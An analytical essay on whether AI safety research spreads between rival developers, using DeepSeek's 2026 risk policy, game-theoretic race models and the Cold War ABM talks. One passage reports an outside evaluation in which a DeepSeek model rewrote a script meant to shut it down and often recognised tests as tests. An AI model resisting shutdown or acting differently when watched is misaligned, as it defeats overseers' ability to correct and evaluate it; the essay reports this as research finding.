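# Does AI safety research done in one country get adopted by rival developers?

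## What it means for a rival to adopt safety research

On December 3, 2026, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published a policy on how it will assess severe risks from its models and decide which models to release, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). American and European developers had been publishing similar documents since 2023. What evidence would show that DeepSeek adopted the practice from them rather than developing it independently?

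AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Much of it comes from companies and institutes in one country, but it applies to models from several. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that a system from one country can cause damage in a rival country, so safety work that only its inventor uses leaves part of the danger in place.

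A rival can adopt safety research without cooperating with the developer that produced it. Bucknall and his co-authors split cooperation into coordination, where parties pursue a common goal separately, and collaboration, where they work on it together, as the American and British governments' AI safety institutes did when they ran a joint testing exercise. Adoption requires neither, because an engineer can read a competitor's paper and use the method without telling anyone.

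### Techniques and norms

A safety technique is a technical method for making an AI system less harmful, or for finding out how harmful it is. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those. Another is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points before someone else does. A safety norm is a shared expectation about how developers should behave, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

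An adopted technique can show up in the model itself, while an adopted norm shows up in the developer's conduct, most clearly when following it is inconvenient. RLHF is a poor guide to how safety research spreads in general because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, it also improves performance, and a developer may adopt it for that reason alone. Other techniques require the developer to give up performance, time or money.

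### The developers and the bodies around them

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (also known as Z.ai, which makes GLM), Tencent and Baidu.

Chinese companies have closer ties to government than their American rivals do. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and has written the country's main AI rules. TC260, a technical standards committee associated with it, followed up the 2023 regulation on generative AI with detailed documents that gave companies a clearer path to compliance (Singer and Sheehan, 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a consortium of companies guided by the Ministry of Industry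 and Information Technology. Its pledges are voluntary, but they can foreshadow law. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) traces Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to work by AIIA groups in 2019 and 2020.

Two other Chinese organisations work directly on severe risks. Concordia AI does research, advises companies and tests models. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute. Together they publish the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to the risks that developers of the most capable models should look for and the lines they should not cross.

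Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes to test advanced models and improve testing methods. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CnAISDA claims strong government support, and Singer and Sheehan find that claim credible.

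### Open weights and guardrails

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), or it can publish them so that anyone can download and run the model. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. DeepSeek releases its models as open-weight models and also hosts them.

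A guardrail is a filter or check that the host places around a model, such as a program that blocks requests showing signs of weapon-making. It runs on the host's server. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the developer does not supply the guardrail with the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it without the guardrail.

Adopting the same safety research can protect less at a company that publishes its model's weights. Suppose two companies use the same research on blocking dangerous requests to build a guardrail. If one company only hosts its model, the guardrail covers every use of it, but if the other also publishes the weights, the guardrail covers only its own website and API. A technique that changes the weights, such as removing hazardous material from the training data, remains in downloaded copies, although people who have the weights can retrain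 the model and weaken its effect.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside test commissioned by DeepSeek, reports results for one of the company's models with and without guardrails. When a task gave the model the opportunity to rewrite a script meant to shut it down, it did so in 40% of cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The testers urge caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising such tests as tests. Against attackers who adapted their prompts to get round its safeguards, guardrails raised the model's safety scores by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk.

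### Five levels of adoption

"Adopting" safety research can mean anything from citing it in a footnote to cancelling a launch because of it. It is useful to separate five levels of adoption because each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **Citing the work.** The developer refers to it in a paper, a policy or a system card, which is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The reference is all the evidence this level needs, and it proves only that someone at the company knew of the work.

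2. **Promising to use it.** The evidence is a signature or a published policy. DeepSeek reached this level in December 2024, when it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which include a promise to red-team their models.

3. **Using it.** Here the evidence has to come from inside the company: a technical report that describes the method in detail, published code, or an account from staff or from an outside evaluator with access.

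4. **Showing its effect in a released model.** This takes a test of the model, preferably a third-party evaluation, which an organisation other than the developer designs and runs. It also takes a comparison. Concordia AI set the DeepSeek model beside its predecessor from April 2026 and found it substantially safer. That establishes an improvement. It leaves open which technique produced the improvement, and who invented the technique.

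5. **Letting it change a release decision.** The evidence is a decision that would have gone the other way without the safety work, such as a delay, a narrower release or a cancellation. Decisions about training can give similar evidence. Liu reports that OpenAI paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safeguards. A rival that held back a finished model because of a test result would have reached the fifth level.

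A developer need not take these steps in order. It can promise to use safety research and never do so, or use it without citing it. Uncited use is easy to miss. DIGITIMES, relaying a *South China Morning Post* story based on unnamed sources, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks, with no details of when or how. Experts told the outlet that Chinese firms keep such work discreet because the authorities are wary of AI risks and the firms fear unsettling the market. If that is right, a Chinese developer's silence is weak evidence that it has adopted nothing, and counts of published documents will understate use more in China than in the United States.

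### Parallel invention

The levels measure how far a practice has gone inside a company, not where it came from. Two developers whose models become good at hacking may each start testing for hacking without looking at the other's work. This parallel invention can look exactly like adoption from outside.

Political scientists have studied the same problem for decades under the name of policy diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, say that diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically condition a government's own decisions. Their null hypothesis is that governments choose independently. They studied the spread of markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. A rival account held that cheaper transport and communication had given every government the same reason to open its economy. Rapidly improving AI models could similarly give every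 developer the same reason to adopt safety testing, even if none were influenced by a rival's research.

Similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of adoption. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, a process, from convergence, the outcome of policies growing alike. Adoption in sequence is not proof either, because independent decisions can produce the same sequence (Braun and Gilardi, 2006). *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) makes this point with a model in which governments try policies whose benefits they do not know in advance. In one version, each government learns only from its own trials. In the other, it also learns from its neighbours' trials. The two versions produce such similar patterns of adoption that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone. Stronger evidence is behaviour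 that makes sense only if one party was watching the other, such as copying an arbitrary detail.

Five kinds of evidence help show whether an AI developer borrowed from a rival's safety research. Dates can rule out borrowing when the supposed source came later, but they cannot prove it. Citations are stronger evidence, though an author tends to cite the nearest source, which may itself have borrowed. Shared wording is probably the best single clue, because two teams facing the same problem may reach the same idea independently but will seldom word it identically. Shared staff or advisers show how the research could have reached the developer. The developer's own account is useful mainly when it credits a rival.

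Singer describes one such case. In May 2024 sixteen companies, nearly all of them from outside China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. The Chinese commitments followed seven months later. They cover much of the same ground, in similar and sometimes identical language, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired them. The sponsors nevertheless presented them as a domestic initiative. Singer argues that an idea in Chinese policy needs Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy, which gives Chinese institutions a standing reason not to advertise a foreign source. The drafters seem to have borrowed selectively. The Chinese text says more about data security and open-source models, but it lacks the centrepiece of the Seoul text, a promise to set red lines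 (levels of risk that a developer must not cross) and to plan for what to do if they are reached.

The same clues give a less direct answer for DeepSeek's 2026 policy. The dates allow borrowing from abroad, but ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of a Chinese framework, written by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek and the European AI Office also have an adviser in common. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model, and in 2026 the Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what to require of outside evaluators. Most likely, DeepSeek drew on the Chinese framework, whose writers follow the foreign debate closely. Whether the practice began abroad therefore depends on where the framework's content came from.

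### Channels and mechanisms

Safety research reaches rivals through three main channels. The widest is open publication, which works in any direction. In 2015, for instance, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing published a neural network design, deep residual nets, that developers everywhere took up. That design advanced capability, but safety papers spread the same way. The second channel is standards bodies, which write agreed technical or management specifications. If TC260, a Chinese standards body, writes a foreign testing practice into a standard, companies in China may follow it without having read the research behind it.

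Networks of scientists, the third channel, pass on judgement and know-how that papers leave out. Political scientists call these networks epistemic communities when governments consult them. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with co-authors in China than with co-authors in any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

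A channel is how an idea reaches a recipient, which is separate from why the recipient acts on it. Simmons and colleagues set out four mechanisms to explain why governments act on ideas they receive, and each has a counterpart among AI developers.

- **Learning:** the adopter sees that something worked elsewhere. A company that takes up RLHF after reading a competitor's results has learned.
- **Competition:** the adopter fears losing business or investment. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, told DIGITIMES that American companies publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising. A rival after the same investors might start publishing its own.
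- **Coercion:** a stronger party changes the costs and benefits, by force, by economic pressure or by controlling information. A Chinese developer that ran extra tests because European law made them a condition of selling there would be responding to coercion in this broad sense.
- **Emulation:** the adopter copies those it regards as leaders, without weighing whether the practice works. A company might publish a risk policy mainly because every leading developer has one.

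A policy can spread through several mechanisms at once. Shipan and Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* examines antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. It found evidence that cities learned from early adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and gave way to pressure from state governments. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. City councils differ greatly from AI companies, but the result is a reason to ask why a developer adopted a safety practice. A developer that wrote a risk policy to look like its peers has less reason to maintain it than one whose own tests found something alarming.

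## What theory predicts about when a rival adopts

A developer considering a rival's safety technique has to weigh what it would gain against what it would give up. What it gives up is the safety cost: the performance, time or money that the technique takes. Some modellers call this a safety tax, as in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. The gain has two parts. One is private, such as a more usable product, legal permission to sell it, or customers who want a safer supplier. The other is the developer's own share of the harm that the technique prevents. As a rule, the developer adopts if

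*G* + *fH* > *C*

where *G* is the private gain, *H* is the total harm avoided, *f* is the fraction of that harm that would have fallen on the developer, and *C* is the safety cost. The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, with *f* set at 5%.

| Technique | *G* | *H* | *fH* | *C* | Does the developer adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training method that also makes answers more useful | 30 | 100 | 5 | 10 | Yes (35 > 10) |
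| A data filter that only reduces harm, nearly all of it to others | 0 | 100 | 5 | 10 | No (5 < 10) |
| The same filter, where a regulator requires it for sale in a market worth 40 in profit | 40 | 100 | 5 | 10 | Yes (45 > 10) |

The training method would pay for itself even if it prevented no harm. The voluntary filter would prevent $100 million of harm for $10 million, but the developer turns it down because other people get $95 million of the benefit. It would adopt the filter if the cost fell below $5 million, or if its share of the harm rose above 10%, for instance because courts made it pay damages. Regulation also changes the decision, but only for a developer that wants to sell in the regulated market.

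Adoption also depends on a laboratory's leaders. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that cautious and reckless laboratories face the same financial incentives, but that the values of a cautious laboratory's leaders partly insulate it from those incentives. A reckless laboratory may reject even convincing safety research because adopting it costs too much. In terms of the rule, cautious leaders count some of the harm to other people as their own, which raises *f*. If the post is right, cautious laboratories will adopt shared safety research first, even though they need it least.

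The rule takes *C* as fixed, but in a competitive market *C* depends on what rivals do. A month of testing costs a developer more when a competitor can use that month to take its customers. Race models are attempts to calculate how much more.

### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some number *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

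Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so the cut brings in *εse*/*μ*. But with *n* teams it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, a loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

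*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity brings the risk down to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

In this model, if every team knows every other team's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five. The leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, so it takes fewer when the second team is close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, it is the weak teams that take chances. Adding teams can then even reduce the risk, provided capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

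A later post, *Information in risky technology races*, reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about openness: public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. A team has less reason to take risks if it learns it is far behind, but more if it learns it is close. The post also cautions against relying too heavily on any one model.

If someone shared a technique that halved the score every team loses for each unit of safety, the effect on the race would be the same as doubling *μ*. With no information and *e* at 1, the risk would fall from 80% to 60% with five teams and from 50% to zero with two. Sharing such techniques with rivals therefore always helps in this model. That conclusion depends on capability being fixed, so that a team cannot use the gain to build something more powerful and more dangerous.

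### How a safety improvement can be offset

In the model from a 2022 working paper on the welfare effects of safety research, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, developers can do exactly that. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which introduces an interactive version of the model, opens with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values and tell every relevant company and government. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy several years later are as risky as before.

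The explanation is risk compensation: people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. It works in three steps.

1. Each company starts with a level of performance that balances profit against the risk of disaster.
2. The discovery makes a system at that level safer.
3. Extra performance now costs less safety than it used to, so the company builds a more powerful system, and its rivals do the same.

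Risk compensation can cancel the entire safety benefit of a discovery. Suppose a company earns profit in proportion to its system's performance *P*, unless a disaster wipes the profit out, and the chance of disaster is *kP*. Its expected profit is then proportional to *P*(1 − *kP*), which is highest at *P* = 1/(2*k*). When *k* is 0.05, the company chooses *P* = 10 and runs a 50% risk. If a shared discovery halves *k* to 0.025, staying at *P* = 10 would cut the risk to 25%. But the company's best choice is now *P* = 20, where the risk is 50% again. This company has no competitor, and Modeling Cooperation notes that competition often makes risk compensation worse.

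The offset fails if the company cannot increase performance. If a shortage of chips holds *P* at 10, the company keeps the whole improvement and its risk falls to 25%. If the limit is 12, the risk falls to 30%. Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit the performance boundary, and concludes that safety research may be most useful to companies that care little about safety, because they are already building the most powerful system they can. A company that was holding back for safety reasons can build a more powerful system, so only a large improvement is sure to leave it safer.

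This is a problem for anyone hoping to spread safety research, because the reckless developers who would benefit most from it have the least reason to adopt it. Some leading developers do seem to be holding back development over safety concerns. Anthropic, for example, postponed a training run, which suggests that it would have started sooner with better safeguards. A company like that could use a rival's technique, the third level of adoption, with little effect on the overall risk from its released models.

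Modeling Cooperation thinks a partial offset is more realistic than a net increase in risk. The risk rises only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the contest has a particular mathematical form, which the group considers highly unlikely in practice.

### Rivals that would otherwise have waited

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states and finds a larger role for net increases in risk. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Losing the race gives a payoff of −*e*, where *e* is less than 1, and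 winning gives 0.

In one of their examples, *e* is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and deploying a version one level below a state's knowledge carries a 5% risk of disaster. The states' choices depend on the risk of deploying the most powerful version.

- Above about 20%, both can hold off while the gap lasts. If they draw level, they deploy the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard holds off, but both states deploy the most powerful version if they draw level.
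- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have, whatever their positions.

Suppose researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% and give the method to both states. Solving the model with the paper's figures shows the overall chance of disaster rising from about 4% to about 17%, because both states now use the most powerful version, which neither used before. If researchers instead cut that version's risk to 8%, the overall chance would be about 9%, still about twice the original level. Stafford and colleagues consistently pick the equilibrium with the least risk, so the result does not depend on assuming that the states fail to coordinate.

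Enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, but it makes a safety improvement more likely to help, since bitter rivals would deploy their most powerful technology anyway. Between moderate rivals, a small improvement can lead a cautious state to deploy that technology. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until they can reduce the risk substantially. Another option is to make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it instead.

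A rival's position in the race also matters. When enmity is high, a laggard whose technology has a decent chance of working will cut corners, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. A laggard with no real chance gives up. If the capable laggard catches up, it can be more careful, since it can get the same performance at less risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support for this. Participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They were playing a simplified game, so the experiment is better evidence about how people react to competition than about how companies decide.

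### Models from 2026

Three recent models deal with related problems, although in none of them does one developer hand a safety technique to another.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to modelling when a rival adopts safety research. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop, up to a maximum speed of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*. The threshold could represent the state of safety research. It is the same for both firms, as if each adopted every advance immediately and for free. Once either firm's capability passes the threshold, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or keep level with the threshold.

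The result depends on how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit (*α*), how strongly its rival's capability lowers it (*β*), and the rate of disaster above the threshold (*λ*). If *λ* is constant, pacing is an equilibrium when *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing is an equilibrium when *λ* is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.3, only racing is an equilibrium when safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5). Both are equilibria at *g* = 0.8, and only pacing is at *g* = 0.9.

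In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better safety research encourages restraint, because a firm gives up less growth by staying safe when the threshold rises faster. It has the opposite effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a safer technology reduces the risk a state takes by deploying early. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances if the danger grows in proportion to a firm's distance above the threshold. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new AI models, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out.

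In the scenarios in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, more safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than slowing development does. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of actual risk. Three laboratories race through a critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every laboratory spends 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, but none slows down, the chance falls to about 54%. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, the laboratories take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and a developer has little reason to slow down by itself.

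Sharing safety findings can also suggest to a rival that the sender is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof an AI capability is dangerous and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders fix the problem, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. This risk is greatest for advanced laboratories, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 61% of public warnings lead the rival to accelerate, and adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts that to 8%. When the laboratory's only reward for warning is the harm prevented, warnings still reduce the overall risk of accidents, because the laboratory would not accept the competitive disadvantage if they didn't. The effect is hard to identify in real cases. Anthropic publicly warned in April 2026 that its unreleased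 model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious software vulnerabilities, but Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether this changed OpenAI's release schedule.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Payments work less well because the leader has no reason to continue them once it is far enough ahead, and the laggard knows this from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. When the stakes are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The model does not include spending on safety, but it suggests that a rival may accept limits on its conduct more readily if it gets knowledge it wants in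 return.

### Assumptions that do not fit AI companies

*Racing to the Precipice* and *Safety Not Guaranteed* both model a race for a single prize, which ends when someone wins. AI companies sell one model after another, and a company that comes second still earns money, so it loses less from a month's delay than these models imply. But the race also has no end point after which companies can be cautious without losing ground, so the pressure to cut corners may be weaker at any one moment and last much longer. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect, because both firms earn profits for as long as they avoid disaster.

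Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team gives up the same amount for a given level of safety, but real developers differ. A company short of chips gives up more when it uses them for testing, and a guardrail protects an open-weight model less than a closed one. The same technique can therefore satisfy the decision rule at one company and fail it at a rival.

The assumption that matters most for adoption is that safety can be measured by a single number. A company might use RLHF because customers like the results, but leave hazardous material in its training data and skip tests for loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop. A model with one number would give this company a middling score, which would not show that it adopted the profitable technique and left the others. Models with a shared safety insight also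 let everyone use it at once, although some know-how passes mainly between people who work together.

These problems make the models' percentages useless as forecasts. The incentives behind them are easier to check, and they lead to several predictions:

- Techniques that improve the product will spread quickly to rivals in every country. Techniques that only reduce harm will spread slowly, and mainly where laws or customers demand them. If costly techniques spread widely without such pressure, the decision rule is missing something important.
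- When a harm-reducing technique becomes cheaper, more rivals will use it even if no law changes.
- Developers will use a legally required technique in the products it covers and, if it is costly, leave it out of the rest.
- Developers that are behind but still able to catch up will skip costly safety work more often than the leaders, especially after a rival has skipped it.
- Where safety concerns were holding a developer back, adopting a better technique will lead to earlier or more powerful releases. Outside tests will then find a smaller fall in overall risk than the technique alone would produce.
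- Developers will seldom delay a release because of a safety test unless they expect their rivals to do the same.

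## Scientists and arms control in the Cold War

Unlike the rivals in most race models, American and Soviet leaders in the 1960s disagreed about how dangerous missile defence was. Many American strategists had concluded that a system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe, while the Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that kept such systems small. By then scientists from the two countries had been arguing about missile defence in private for eight years, and researchers have been trying ever since to work out whether those arguments affected the Soviet decision to sign.

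### Epistemic communities

Much of that research uses an idea from Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

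- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the main problems in their field, from which they work out what different policies would achieve
- standards for weighing evidence and deciding whether a claim is valid
- a policy project, meaning a set of practices that they direct at those problems, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result

The causal claim that goes with this definition is that experts can change policy when governments are uncertain. Governments often face technical problems in which the outcome depends on what other states do and nobody can fully predict the consequences, so leaders may not know what is in their own country's interest. They turn to experts to explain how the process works and where each decision is likely to lead, and the explanation can change what leaders want. If the experts then gain influence inside ministries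 and international organisations, their view can outlast the circumstances that first brought them in. Leaders who accept that view may also persuade leaders elsewhere, so that several states adopt the same policy.

According to Haas, how far a state follows experts still depends heavily on the distribution of power between states. One contributor to the issue, John Ikenberry, found that experts on the postwar economy could agree only in areas removed from political fighting. To judge whether a community of experts had mattered, the contributors compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. The second comparison is hard for nuclear weapons, because there was only one Soviet leadership to observe.

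### Why a defence could be dangerous

Emanuel Adler's article *The Emergence of Cooperation* traces the idea of nuclear arms control from a group of American thinkers to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so leaders relied on abstract models instead of experience. Adler argues that these models influenced leaders' expectations because they were technical and scientific.

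The models had the surprising implication that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming missiles, could encourage a first strike. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy four-fifths of the victim's missiles on the ground. The victim could still fire back 200, which gives the attacker a strong reason not to start. But if the attacker had 200 interceptors, each able to stop one missile, it could block all 200. The same interceptors would stop only a fifth of an opening attack by all 1,000 missiles. If both countries had interceptors, each would therefore do much better by striking first, and in a crisis each would fear that the other was about to. Strategists said that such a system was bad for crisis stability.

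Missile defence would also intensify the arms race. If a fifth of a country's missiles survived a surprise attack and interceptors stopped half of those, the country would need 2,000 missiles to get 200 through, twice as many as it needed without interceptors. Or it could put two warheads on each missile it already had. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, argued that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, so a country that tried to defend itself against missiles would spend a great deal and end up no safer. Risk compensation also cancels protection, but through a developer's own behaviour rather than a rival's.

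The argument assumes that each country should leave its own population exposed to retaliation. It was strange to expect the Soviet military to accept this, since it still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent and so had no use for crisis stability.

### Pugwash and the talks of 1964

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs gave American scientists their best opportunity to make the case. The conferences began in 1957 in Pugwash, Canada, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. American and Soviet scientists had had almost no chance to discuss security with each other before then. In principle, participants spoke only for themselves.

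In practice, governments tried to steer the Pugwash meetings. The Soviet government hoped to use them for propaganda and monitored its delegates there. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of recent work on Pugwash, describes pressure on the American side as well. Some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House, partly because it made them more credible to foreigners. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred advisers to its arms control agency from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

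The Soviet delegates did not accept the American view of missile defence at first. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* reports that Americans argued in the 1964 talks that a determined enemy could defeat an anti-ballistic missile system and that deploying one would stimulate an arms race, and that they proposed a treaty. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical. He was more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans, and two American scientists who had met him before and after thought the meetings were the reason. Two senior Soviet scientists later helped to persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the country's nuclear fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences.

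Soviet scientists could have read the same argument in American journals, but American authors wrote about what was good for the United States, and Soviet readers had little reason to trust them. In conversation, an American could explain why limits served Soviet interests too, answer objections, and try again a few months later. The Americans could also share the argument without revealing anything about their weapons, which made it easier to pass on than the design of a weapon lock. They mainly passed on a belief about causes, the second item on Haas's list. Not everyone at Pugwash agreed about values. Japanese participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and objected when American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point.

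The idea also reached Moscow through an official channel. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), by the Russian research institute PIR Center, quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington in 1964. Over lunch on January 16 that year, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told Dobrynin that both countries could feasibly renounce major ABM systems, which would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was still resisting the idea that month.

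Some Soviet citizens also came to oppose missile defence by thinking about the technology and reading American debates. The best known is Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, who did not attend the Pugwash conferences. In July 1967 he wrote to the party leadership, urging it to accept an American offer to limit anti-ballistic missile systems. Because these people reached their view partly on their own, Soviet opposition to missile defence would probably have grown somewhat even without Pugwash.

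### Kosygin at Glassboro

The United States made that offer at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, where President Lyndon Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier. British leaders had already made the case against defences to Kosygin in talks earlier that year, telling him that developing defensive weapons leads to further development of offensive ones. Kosygin said that he fully understood the technicalities and cost of ABM systems, according to a record published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents.

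At Glassboro, McNamara explained to Kosygin over lunch why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Johnson told Kosygin that he had held back from authorising a full American system so that the two countries could explore an agreement, and asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin replied that the American proposals seemed to cover only defensive systems and that he could not agree to such an approach.

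Johnson tried again in the afternoon, explaining that he meant offensive weapons as well. Kosygin answered that he was still shocked by McNamara's speech about offensive weapons being cheaper. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that he thought it showed a "commercial approach" to the problem. The Americans found this puzzling, as shown by a secret letter sent from Moscow to Secretary of State Dean Rusk in August 1967 and published by the National Security Archive. Its writer had told Dobrynin that the Soviet government must have misunderstood, since Washington was not trying to freeze an advantage.

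The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967, considerably more than the Soviet Union, and a limit on defences alone would have left that lead in place. If Kosygin suspected this, it would explain his objections at Glassboro quite well. We can therefore infer little from them about whether he thought defences were destabilising. But three years of contact between scientists, together with at least two official explanations, had not been enough to make him accept the American proposal.

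### From refusal to the ABM Treaty

The Soviet position changed over the next year. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABM systems while a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller forum that had grown out of Pugwash. In mid-1968 the Soviet government agreed to talks on offensive and defensive weapons together. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. Once they began, Soviet negotiators themselves proposed extensive limits on defences.

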